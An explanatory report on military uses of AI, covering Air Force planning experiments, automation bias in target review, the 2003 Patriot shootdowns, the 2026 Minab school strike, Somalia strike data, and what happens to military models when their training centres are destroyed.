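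Suppose 100 pallets of shells have to reach an artillery battery within range of enemy drones. On the short road, 80 arrive after three hours and the enemy destroys the rest. On the long road, 95 arrive after six hours. Software can estimate both outcomes, but which is better depends on when the guns will run out of shells and what happens if they do.

The estimates also change once convoys act on them. If the software always picks the long road because it is safer, the enemy will notice and move its drones there. If the enemy can cover only one of two similar roads, choosing at random gives a convoy an even chance of avoiding the ambush, but always taking the "best" road gives it no chance once the enemy has learned the habit. Military routes, unlike a parcel company's, therefore have to be somewhat unpredictable.

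Planning better routes doesn't speed up the sorting of supplies. Waller (2026), in *What Autonomous Forklifts Have to Do with Surviving a Contested Battlefield*, imagines sixty soldiers with forklifts repacking ammunition, parts and medical supplies for three brigades. They have been in one place for fourteen hours and need six more, and the enemy has been watching them for the last four. In this scenario, faster forklifts may save more lives than better route planning.

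The US Army is investing in software that allocates supplies at machine speed. Walton College's *Autonomy Without Alignment Is Fragility* warns that rules that work in one theatre of war may fail in another. It recommends limits on what the software may decide and a fallback method for allocating supplies if the software fails.

### Plans written by software

A course of action is an outline plan for which forces will do what, in what order, to achieve a commander's aim. Staff officers usually prepare several, and the commander picks one. In a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), the US Air Force has tested whether software can write courses of action. In each experiment, software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools alongside battle managers, the officers and airmen who direct aircraft during an operation.

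In the first, held in spring 2025, battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to Executive Gov. The Air Force said the prototypes made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

The second, in July 2025, was about matching weapons and aircraft to targets. Six companies and an Air Force team took part. Major General Robert Claude said that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put this at a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. But DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, as saying that the machines were sixteen times faster.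 Eight seconds against 16 minutes is a 120-fold difference in time alone, so the two men must have been measuring different things.

Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Such an error is easy to miss because the aircraft, weapon and target look sensible together. Ohlund said that the software's error rates were similar to people's, and that a single fix could have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

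Checking the plans uses up much of the time saved. If an officer spends one minute on each of the ten plans, the job takes just over ten minutes instead of 16. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or over 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 options in the roughly three minutes available for each problem, so the officer looks at the few that the software ranks highest, and the ranking determines much of the decision. The U.S. Army's *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data* warns that unfiltered recommendations can overwhelm command posts that already have too much information.

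The software achieved its best result in the third experiment, in September 2025. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting navy ship. People took around 19 minutes to produce plans, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account.

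The comparison favours the machines in several ways. It sets the best of several tools against people's typical performance. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, whose contents the operators often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. The simulation included weather, which the software had handled badly in July, only when staff added it by hand.

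Even so, real staffs are also tired, rushed and unfamiliar with some of the forces they have to use, and the gap between 97 percent and 48 percent is too large to dismiss. It shows that software can combine known facts about fuel, range and weapons very well under time pressure. But Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

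In May 2026 the Air Force linked three AI tools. One identified what was happening, another matched forces to it and the third wrote courses of action. A battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia, said his team completed five or six tasks in 50 minutes to an hour, the time one task had taken before (DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). But errors can accumulate when tools are linked. If each tool is right 97 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right about 91 percent of the time, and if each is right 70 percent of the time, that falls to about 34 percent.

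In a later sprint, the rules of engagement changed while the operators were working. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Ohlund on the need for ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, but gives no figures for speed or viability. Ambiguous problems are the better test, since a plan that looks sound to an assessor may still fail against an enemy who reacts to it.

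### The case for looking beyond targeting

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that the public discussion of military AI is vague about everything except targeting, and that the armed forces are missing gains in other work. They start from the artillery exercise in which about 20 people did targeting work that had once taken 2,000. Other staff work also involves gathering scattered information, checking it and coordinating between units, so they expect similarly large gains there.

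Their more ambitious example is the air tasking cycle, the process that produces the daily order for every aircraft in a campaign. It takes 72 hours, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War. Staff turn the commander's guidance into priorities, choose targets, match them with weapons and aircraft, and write an order that specifies everything down to call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling points. The target list closes 36 hours before the first flight. One of the two researchers saw this frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a couple of dozen known targets became urgent but still had to wait three or four days.

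The delay occurs because each change affects others. A new strike takes aircraft from another mission, which then needs replacements, and all the aircraft need tankers and escorts. Software could rework the schedule in minutes, much as delivery companies do when an urgent parcel arrives. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would still have experienced people choose the weapons and plan each attack in detail.

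Such a system could also prevent some mistakes. Headquarters often keep separate copies of the same target list in spreadsheets and slides. If staff move a building to the no-strike list because of new information, a planner with yesterday's copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it.

The main obstacle is getting data about the military's own forces. Suppose a strike needs four long-range missiles, and a squadron has two free pilots and two free F-35s that can carry two missiles each. The squadron's files may be the only record of whether those pilots are qualified to use the missile. Without that information, the software could assign the strike to pilots who aren't qualified.

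The argument is persuasive about where the work is slow, but less so about how much AI would save. The two proposed systems don't exist, and the expected gains are based on an exercise that involved a different task. The researchers warn that commanders who see one step speed up may cut the staff and time for the steps that still need judgment.

One use of AI in the war with Iran supported aircrews without choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May 2026 that getting top-secret intelligence about threats into a cockpit used to take 20 to 30 minutes. Nine people with AI tools lowered its classification and delivered it in two or three seconds, with humans on the loop (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). Conley said this had saved many aircraft but did not say how many.

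### Plentiful data and clear goals

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, offer a way to tell which military tasks suit AI. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as when a part will fail. Judgment says what matters, such as how much risk to accept before an evacuation. AI makes prediction cheaper, and Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, argue that this makes good judgment more valuable, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. They sort tasks in this way:

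| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Logistics sits in the easiest box because peacetime bureaucracies keep good records and know what they want. That describes a depot ordering tyres for trucks at home much better than one near the front, where jamming interrupts stock reports, units in hiding stay off the radio, and last month's consumption is a poor guide to next week's offensive. The goal may still be clear there, but the sparse data move the task into the same box as targeting errors. If two brigades both need the last shells, the judgment becomes difficult too, and logistics moves into the same box as strategy and command.

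Enemies deliberately push it in that direction. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an opponent facing a good prediction system to change the problem, as the ambush on the "safe" road does. They add that good data and clear judgment may be less available in war than in business. The data-sharing that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend would help with records stored in the wrong place, but it can't supply reports that a jammed unit never sent.

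As this theory predicts, the best tool in DASH succeeded after people had put its data in order. But unfamiliar problems reduced people's performance more than the software's, so people do not have an advantage in every new situation. They have one when the facts are missing or the aim is in dispute, and DASH supplied both the facts and the aim.

### Supply sets the pace

Targeting software doesn't produce missiles. If a force has a stock $S$ of guided weapons, uses $r$ a day and receives $p$ a day, the stock lasts

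$$T = \frac{S}{r - p}$$

days, as long as it uses more than it receives. With 10,000 weapons and 50 arriving each day, a force that fires 250 a day can continue for 50 days. At 450 a day it runs out in 25. After that it can fire only what arrives, however many targets are on the screen. A commander who sees this coming has to ration weapons, and a longer list of targets is then worth less than a good reason for choosing among them. Faster resupply can get shells from a depot to the guns sooner, but it also empties the depot sooner unless factories can keep up.

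Rivals watch an army's supplies for clues about its intentions. In January 2022 American officials saw Russia's movement of blood supplies towards Ukraine as a sign that it was ready to invade, and it invaded the next month. Forecasting software might recommend sending blood, fuel and shells forward during a crisis because a shortage is likely. A rival would see the trucks in satellite images without knowing about the forecast, and could mistake a precaution for the start of an attack.

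## How much do humans still decide when AI proposes the targets?

American commanders say that a person approves every strike their software helps to prepare. The value of that approval depends partly on how long the person has to decide, which is easy to calculate, and partly on whether people overrule a machine when they should, which is much harder to measure.

### Minutes per target

Take an illustrative headquarters with ten reviewers on duty round the clock, which would need at least thirty people working in shifts. Together they have

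$$10 \times 24 \times 60 = 14{,}400$$

person-minutes a day. With 1,000 nominated targets a day, each one gets 14.4 minutes. With 5,000, each gets 2.9 minutes. In fourteen minutes a reviewer can open recent images of a building and look up when anyone last confirmed what goes on inside it. In three minutes there is time to read the summary on the screen and not much else.

Suppose 5 percent of the AI's target nominations are wrong. On a day with 1,000 nominations, reviewers who catch 80 percent of the 50 errors let 10 through. If the volume rises to 5,000 nominations a day and haste cuts the catch rate to 40 percent, reviewers let 150 of the 250 errors through, which is fifteen times as many as before, although the number of nominations rose only fivefold.

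The number of mistakes that get past review is

$$M = N e (1 - c)$$

where $N$ is the number of nominations, $e$ is the share that are wrong and $c$ is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Better software lowers $e$, and in principle that could make up for worse review. With 1,000 nominations and a catch rate of 40 percent, $e$ would have to fall from 5 percent to about 1.7 percent to bring the mistakes back down to 10. People who favour AI targeting expect $e$ to fall, and people who fear it expect $c$ to fall. Neither figure is public for the war with Iran.

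The example understates the time people spent on some targets. Staff had prepared hundreds of the first day's targets in Iran before the war, so someone had presumably spent more than a few minutes on each of those. But the example also overstates how well people review targets, because it assumes they never tire and check the thousandth as carefully as the first.

### When people defer to machines

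Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people rely on a computer aid in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students in a simple flight simulation watched gauges that were always correct, some with an aid that was usually right and some without. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

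Professionals did little better. Mosier and colleagues had tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator a year earlier, and every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down. About two-thirds of them later remembered supporting signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown. These false memories matter for targeting because investigators often have to rely on what an officer remembers checking.

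Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the question in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. Some then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, described as more or less competent. They could change their answer after seeing the advice.

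Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and how the adviser was described also made a difference. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course on a new targeting tool could leave them more credulous than no course at all.

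Holbrook and colleagues studied something closer to a decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one had been marked and decide whether to fire a drone missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most people reversed their decision. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time and their final answers about 50 percent, no better than chance.

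None of these people was choosing targets in a war. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to go on, so if they believed the adviser was competent, they had good reason to defer to it. Deference becomes a problem when people trust the machine more than its reliability justifies. Users in the field can also trust it too little, as the analysts in Somalia may have done when they gave up on an early version of Maven. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that people who are free to reject a machine's advice will do so when they should. Just Security also warns that analysts who seldom form their own judgment may gradually lose the skill.

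### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. People were at the controls both times, but human control failed in a different way each time.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet returning from a strike, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) recounts that the inquiry found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, using criteria broad enough to fit a descending jet. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, did not get through. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and lacked the communications equipment to check with a wider network. According to the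 British Ministry of Defence, their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

The crew approved the shot, but nearly everything they knew about the object came from the machine they were supposed to be checking.

After that, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that they could not fire without permission. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes how a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens on 2 April. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, but had not yet decided to fire. The system was still in auto-fire mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

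The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that operators of the Patriot missile system had learned to trust its software. The system's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to lead a battery to hit a friendly aircraft. A targeting officer with a day to examine a building is much better placed to catch a mistake than a crew with a minute, provided the officer has information besides the recommendation.

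### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in the country's south. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter strongly critical of the Trump administration, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. It was the start of the school week, and The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) reports that families were hurrying to fetch their children when the missiles hit.

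The number of dead is uncertain. In March, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations put it at 175 or more, and Michigan Public (2026) reported a figure of at least 165. A UN mission later reported 157. Bloomberg's September investigation, which Erfan summarises, found more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. In all of these counts, most of the dead were children.

The building had once been part of a military base. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that a fence separating it from the base was built between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls were added. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still had the building coded as military when it passed the target to Central Command. In March, investigators did not fully understand how such old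 data had been passed on.

Later reports describe at least two missed chances to correct the stale record. An American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't linked to the main military intelligence database. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). So time pressure did matter, though perhaps not because an officer had only three minutes at a screen. The record had been out of date for years, and people had skipped the check meant to catch it.

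AI's role is still disputed. Officials told The New York Times in March that the error probably did not come from new technology. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said much the same in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Klare calls AI's role unclear, but cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

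These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People failed to update the record, and software may then have carried the outdated record into a list of proposed targets. The September reporting adds that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, and that some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of the American coverage by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

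If both statements are accurate, some officers believed the software was making a check that its maker says it was never meant to make. This is the error of omission from the flight simulator. It could happen even if everything on the screen was correct, because the lack of a warning was enough to reassure people. Counting how often officers reject Maven's recommendations would therefore miss part of the problem, because these officers were misled by something Maven did not display.

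Palantir has also said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly running inside Maven at the time. The Decoder mentions earlier reports that the combined system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that doesn't show that Claude was involved in this strike. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A company can't do much to correct its model if it doesn't know how the model contributed to a strike.

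President Trump first blamed Iran for the attack, then said he was not certain who was responsible, and then that he would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The formal investigation began in March, with plans to interview everyone from those who planned the strike to those who carried it out. On 19 May the head of Central Command told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review.

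Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Officials involved in the inquiry said that some people in the Pentagon had known within hours that the United States was responsible, but the government had not publicly accepted responsibility as of September. The UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision.

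Petraeus is probably right that a human made the final decision, but the public still does not know who approved the target, how long they looked at it, whether they saw the date of the underlying intelligence, or whether Maven proposed the building as a new target or repeated an entry from an older list.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One disaster can't show whether AI generally makes strikes more or less dangerous for civilians. Shabibi looked for a pattern in Somalia, in the November 2026 study for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, and Maven's image-recognition software reached the Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side of that date. The deaths per strike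 in the last row are calculated from the first two rows.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths rose more than threefold, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 or so deaths reflect a higher death rate per strike. If Maven helped find more targets, it may also have contributed to the increase in strikes, but commanders had other reasons to strike more often.

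The main one was a rule change in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2020). This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The change came about nine months before Maven arrived, so the period before Maven includes both strict and loose rules, while the period after it falls entirely under the loose ones. One would expect such a change to increase the harm per strike even without new software.

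The numbers are also small. One in seven is about nine of 64 strikes, and a little over one in five is just over thirty of 153. Even if the true risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time. Airwars counts a minimum number of deaths, so better local reporting would also raise the total.

Strike records might separate what the figures can't, but the number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided is classified, and Shabibi concedes that it is close to impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The study's more modest finding is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is fair, and it counts against people who promised that better detection would protect civilians, but it doesn't show that Maven increased harm.

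A 2018 US strike in Somalia shows how much can go wrong among the people involved. A missile hit a vehicle near El Buur, and the US military announced that it had killed five "terrorists". The dead included a 22-year-old woman and her 4-year-old daughter. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) describes the military's own review, which a journalist obtained. According to the review, the analysts felt pressure to strike as quickly as possible and disagreed about who was in the vehicle. Their doubt did not stop the attack, whether or not software had marked the vehicle.

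### The case for letting software propose

Military officers who favour AI targeting would say that El Buur supports their case. People miss things, get tired and give in to pressure, and did so long before Maven. A case closely resembling Minab occurred in May 1999, with no AI involved. An American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that the databases meant to catch such errors did not contain the embassy's correct location.

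Software that could search every database might have prevented Minab, because it would have had a fair chance of showing the analyst's note about the change of use to the officer reviewing the target. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command, supports using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can, Task & Purpose reports. Even *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI that calls for urgent policy attention to autonomous weapons, acknowledges a serious case for AI in data processing and decision support. The benefit depends on someone connecting the databases first, and nobody had done that for the analyst's note.

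Software can also change how reviewers spend their time. In the illustrative headquarters, if 900 of the 1,000 nominations are routine and good software prepares them well enough to review in five minutes each, they take 4,500 of the 14,400 person-minutes. That leaves 99 minutes for each of the other 100 nominations, nearly seven times the original average.

The argument works only if the hard cases are recognized as hard. A target in the open with three contradictory reports obviously needs a second look, but the school at Minab had a fixed location and a long-standing military code, so it could easily have looked routine. The most dangerous errors make a target seem simple, and if a system sorted targets by apparent difficulty, reviewers would spend the least time on those errors. They could reduce this danger by also examining a random sample of the routine targets at length.

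In the best-known public comparison of the software's mistakes with people's, from 2024, soldiers recognised tanks more reliably than Maven did. Air Force Times adds that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Developers have had more than two years to improve on that, and recognising objects is only part of choosing a target. A tool that is worse than an analyst at recognising tanks may still be better at noticing that two records of the same building conflict.

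David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Central Command says its use of AI falls in the first category. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a statement quoted by Newswav. No public evidence shows that this was untrue in Iran. But the experiments and the Patriot inquiries suggest that a person can make the final decision while contributing very little to it.

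### The September hearing

This gap between approving and deciding came up at a hearing in Congress on 16 September 2026, three days before the Bloomberg investigation appeared. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the hearing notice, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir. Oliverio reported that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make.

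Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, describes armed forces bringing AI into decisions about targets, the level of force and how much civilian harm an attack may cause. Judgments about civilian harm are the hardest to review in a hurry, because a figure for expected deaths depends on assumptions about who is in a building at a given hour, and a reviewer who sees only the figure has nothing to compare it with. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House fears approval could become "a mere formality".

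A log of how long each reviewer spent, what they opened and how often they rejected a target would do much to show how much humans still decide. The American record so far is not encouraging. In February 2024 the United States carried out dozens of strikes in Iraq and Syria with acknowledged help from AI, and a man named Abdul-Rahman became the first known civilian killed in them, according to Newswav. Asked later about civilian deaths in Iraq, the Department of War replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used, Tech Policy Press reports.

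In June 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona proposed requiring such an account for Iran. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ansari, 2026) would give the defence secretary 60 days to report to Congress on the use of AI to plan, target, carry out and evaluate strikes between 28 February and 10 June. If the report separated the strikes that began with a software proposal from those that did not, and gave the civilian harm for each, readers could make the comparison that the Somalia figures do not allow.

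## What happens to military AI when training infrastructure is destroyed or cut off?

A denial attack on a computing centre stops new models and updates but doesn't erase the models already in service. Much of the damage therefore takes weeks or months to appear.

A hypothetical army has three AI programs. A vehicle detector runs on a chip inside each drone. A second program, which headquarters staff reach over a network, searches satellite images and intercepted messages. A supply model forecasts demand for shells and spare parts on a depot's own server. Missiles then destroy the computing centre that trained all three and prepares their updates.

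### The first hours

Nothing changes for the drone crews, because each drone carries its own copy of the detector. The depot's forecast still runs the next morning, as long as stock reports come in.

At headquarters, the effect depends on where inference happens. If the search program runs on servers in another city, it keeps working, and staff may not notice the attack at first. It stops immediately if it runs in the building where it was trained, and analysts go back to opening images one at a time. An army could easily have put training and inference in the same building, since they can share the same expensive chips and one guarded site costs less than two.

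An attacker can also cut off a model without touching the servers that run it. Data centres need power, cooling and cables, and a headquarters that loses its connection can't use a distant model. But engineers can usually repair a cable sooner than they can replace a building full of chips.

### The following weeks

With no updates, the models begin to drift. Suppose each starts at 90 percent accuracy and becomes unusable at 70 percent. If accuracy falls at a steady rate $r$, the model lasts

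$$T = \frac{A_0 - A_{\min}}{r}$$

where $A_0$ is the starting accuracy and $A_{\min}$ the lowest acceptable one. A front-line detector that loses 3 points a week lasts 20/3, or about 7 weeks. A supply model that loses 1 point a month lasts 20 months.

This assumes the attack comes just after an update. If engineers retrain the detector every two weeks and the attack comes the day before the next retraining is due, accuracy is already down to about 84 percent, and the detector has less than five weeks left.

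The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how urgent retraining can be. When Maven's algorithms did badly on snow and Russian tanks in early 2022, technology companies retrained them overnight. An army that lost its training centre that week would have had to keep using the bad models. Those models had never suited Ukraine, so the episode doesn't measure how quickly a suitable model gets worse. The Pentagon also aims to give its users new commercial models within 30 days of release, but the timing of those updates depends on when companies finish their models, not on what the enemy does.

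Drones that follow a vehicle after a pilot has marked it should suffer less from drift than drones that find vehicles themselves, because they rely mostly on how the vehicle looked a moment ago and much less on old training pictures. This kind of tracking, Ukraine's most practical use of AI, is therefore one of the hardest uses to weaken by stopping updates.

Once updates stop, a vehicle detector's accuracy rarely falls at a steady rate. It might drop from 90 percent to 65 percent over a weekend if the enemy covers all its vehicles with a new kind of netting. An enemy that has just destroyed the training centre knows that no update is coming, so it has a strong reason to change its camouflage. If it can't, or has few vehicles left to disguise, the old detector may stay useful for months.

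In surveillance, even a small loss of accuracy can create a lot of work for analysts. In the earlier example of 100,000 objects and 500 real targets, the software produced 1,470 alerts, about a third of them correct. If drift raises its false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 2 percent, analysts get 2,465 alerts, two-thirds more than before, and only 19 percent are correct.

The supply model drifts slowly in ordinary conditions, but it constantly needs new stock reports and repair records. If the army kept those in the destroyed centre, the forecasts stop on the first day, even though the weights are undamaged and would have stayed useful for another 20 months. An enemy may have less interest in causing this failure. Kunertova considers an attack on NATO over its use of AI for predictive maintenance comparatively unlikely, and concentrates on drones and decision-support systems.

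| | Hours | Weeks | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Targeting** (detector on a drone) | Keeps working | Misses vehicles with new camouflage | Crews go back to finding targets by eye |
| **Surveillance** (search program at headquarters) | Stops if the same site ran it | Sends analysts more false alerts | Fails to recognise new equipment |
| **Logistics** (forecast at a depot) | Keeps working if the stock data survive | Changes little unless the fighting does | Errors grow, and officers hold larger reserves |

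The army may not know how much accuracy its models have lost. To measure it, someone has to label recent images by hand and compare those labels with the software's output. If the people and computers that did this were at the destroyed centre, commanders know that the update is late, but not whether the detector is 87 percent accurate or 72 percent.

### The missing next model

Replacing the largest models is slower than updating small ones. Suppose the centre was 40 days into a 60-day run that used 20,000 chips to train a new language model. The remaining 20 days of work amount to 400,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). A backup site with 5,000 chips would need 80 days to finish that work, so the model would arrive at least 60 days late.

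That is the outcome if the backup site has a recent checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained weights. If the only checkpoints were in the building that burned, the backup site has to restart training from the beginning. The run then takes 240 days, and the model is 220 days late.

The drone detector is small enough to avoid most of this delay. If retraining it takes eight chips for a day, the army can do it on a few rented machines, provided the labelled pictures have survived. A denial attack on computing power alone could therefore delay a language model by most of a year while barely interrupting updates to the drones.

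Rebuilding may also take longer in wartime than in peacetime. Morales reports in *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* that the war with Iran disrupted supplies of helium, aluminium and natural gas, which chipmakers and their suppliers need.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The best-documented wartime attacks on large data centres are Iran's strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing and storage. The strikes are useful evidence of what happens when a large computing site is lost. But these were commercial cloud sites, and there is no public evidence that anyone was training military AI at them.

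Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian Shahed drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A third, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes that damage to debris, while AWS described a drone strike close to the site. For the first 24 hours, AWS said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", according to EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet whose own website was down. AWS later reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

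AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and networks. If one fails, the others are supposed to take over. The UAE region has three zones, and the drones knocked out two of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Bahrain lost one. If a region has $n$ equal zones and loses $k$ of them, the survivors can carry all the work only if normal use was no more than

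$$u = \frac{n-k}{n}$$

of total capacity. With three zones, AWS can lose one and carry on if it normally uses at most two-thirds of its machines. To survive the loss of two, it would have to leave two-thirds of them idle, and the last zone would also need a copy of everyone's data. Companies plan for a fire or power cut at one site, but few pay for that much spare capacity in case of a coordinated attack. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, likewise explains the failure by the damage to several sites at once.

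The outages affected the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, payment firms and several of the UAE's largest banks. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that banking, payments and ride-hailing were disrupted for more than 24 hours. Many services then came back fairly quickly. EnterpriseAM moved its website to another AWS region and restored the missing data by hand from copies in its own office systems.

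Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). An attack would probably reveal that role only if some military system failed as a result. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. It suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, disrupt ordinary life there and send a message to companies that support the US military.

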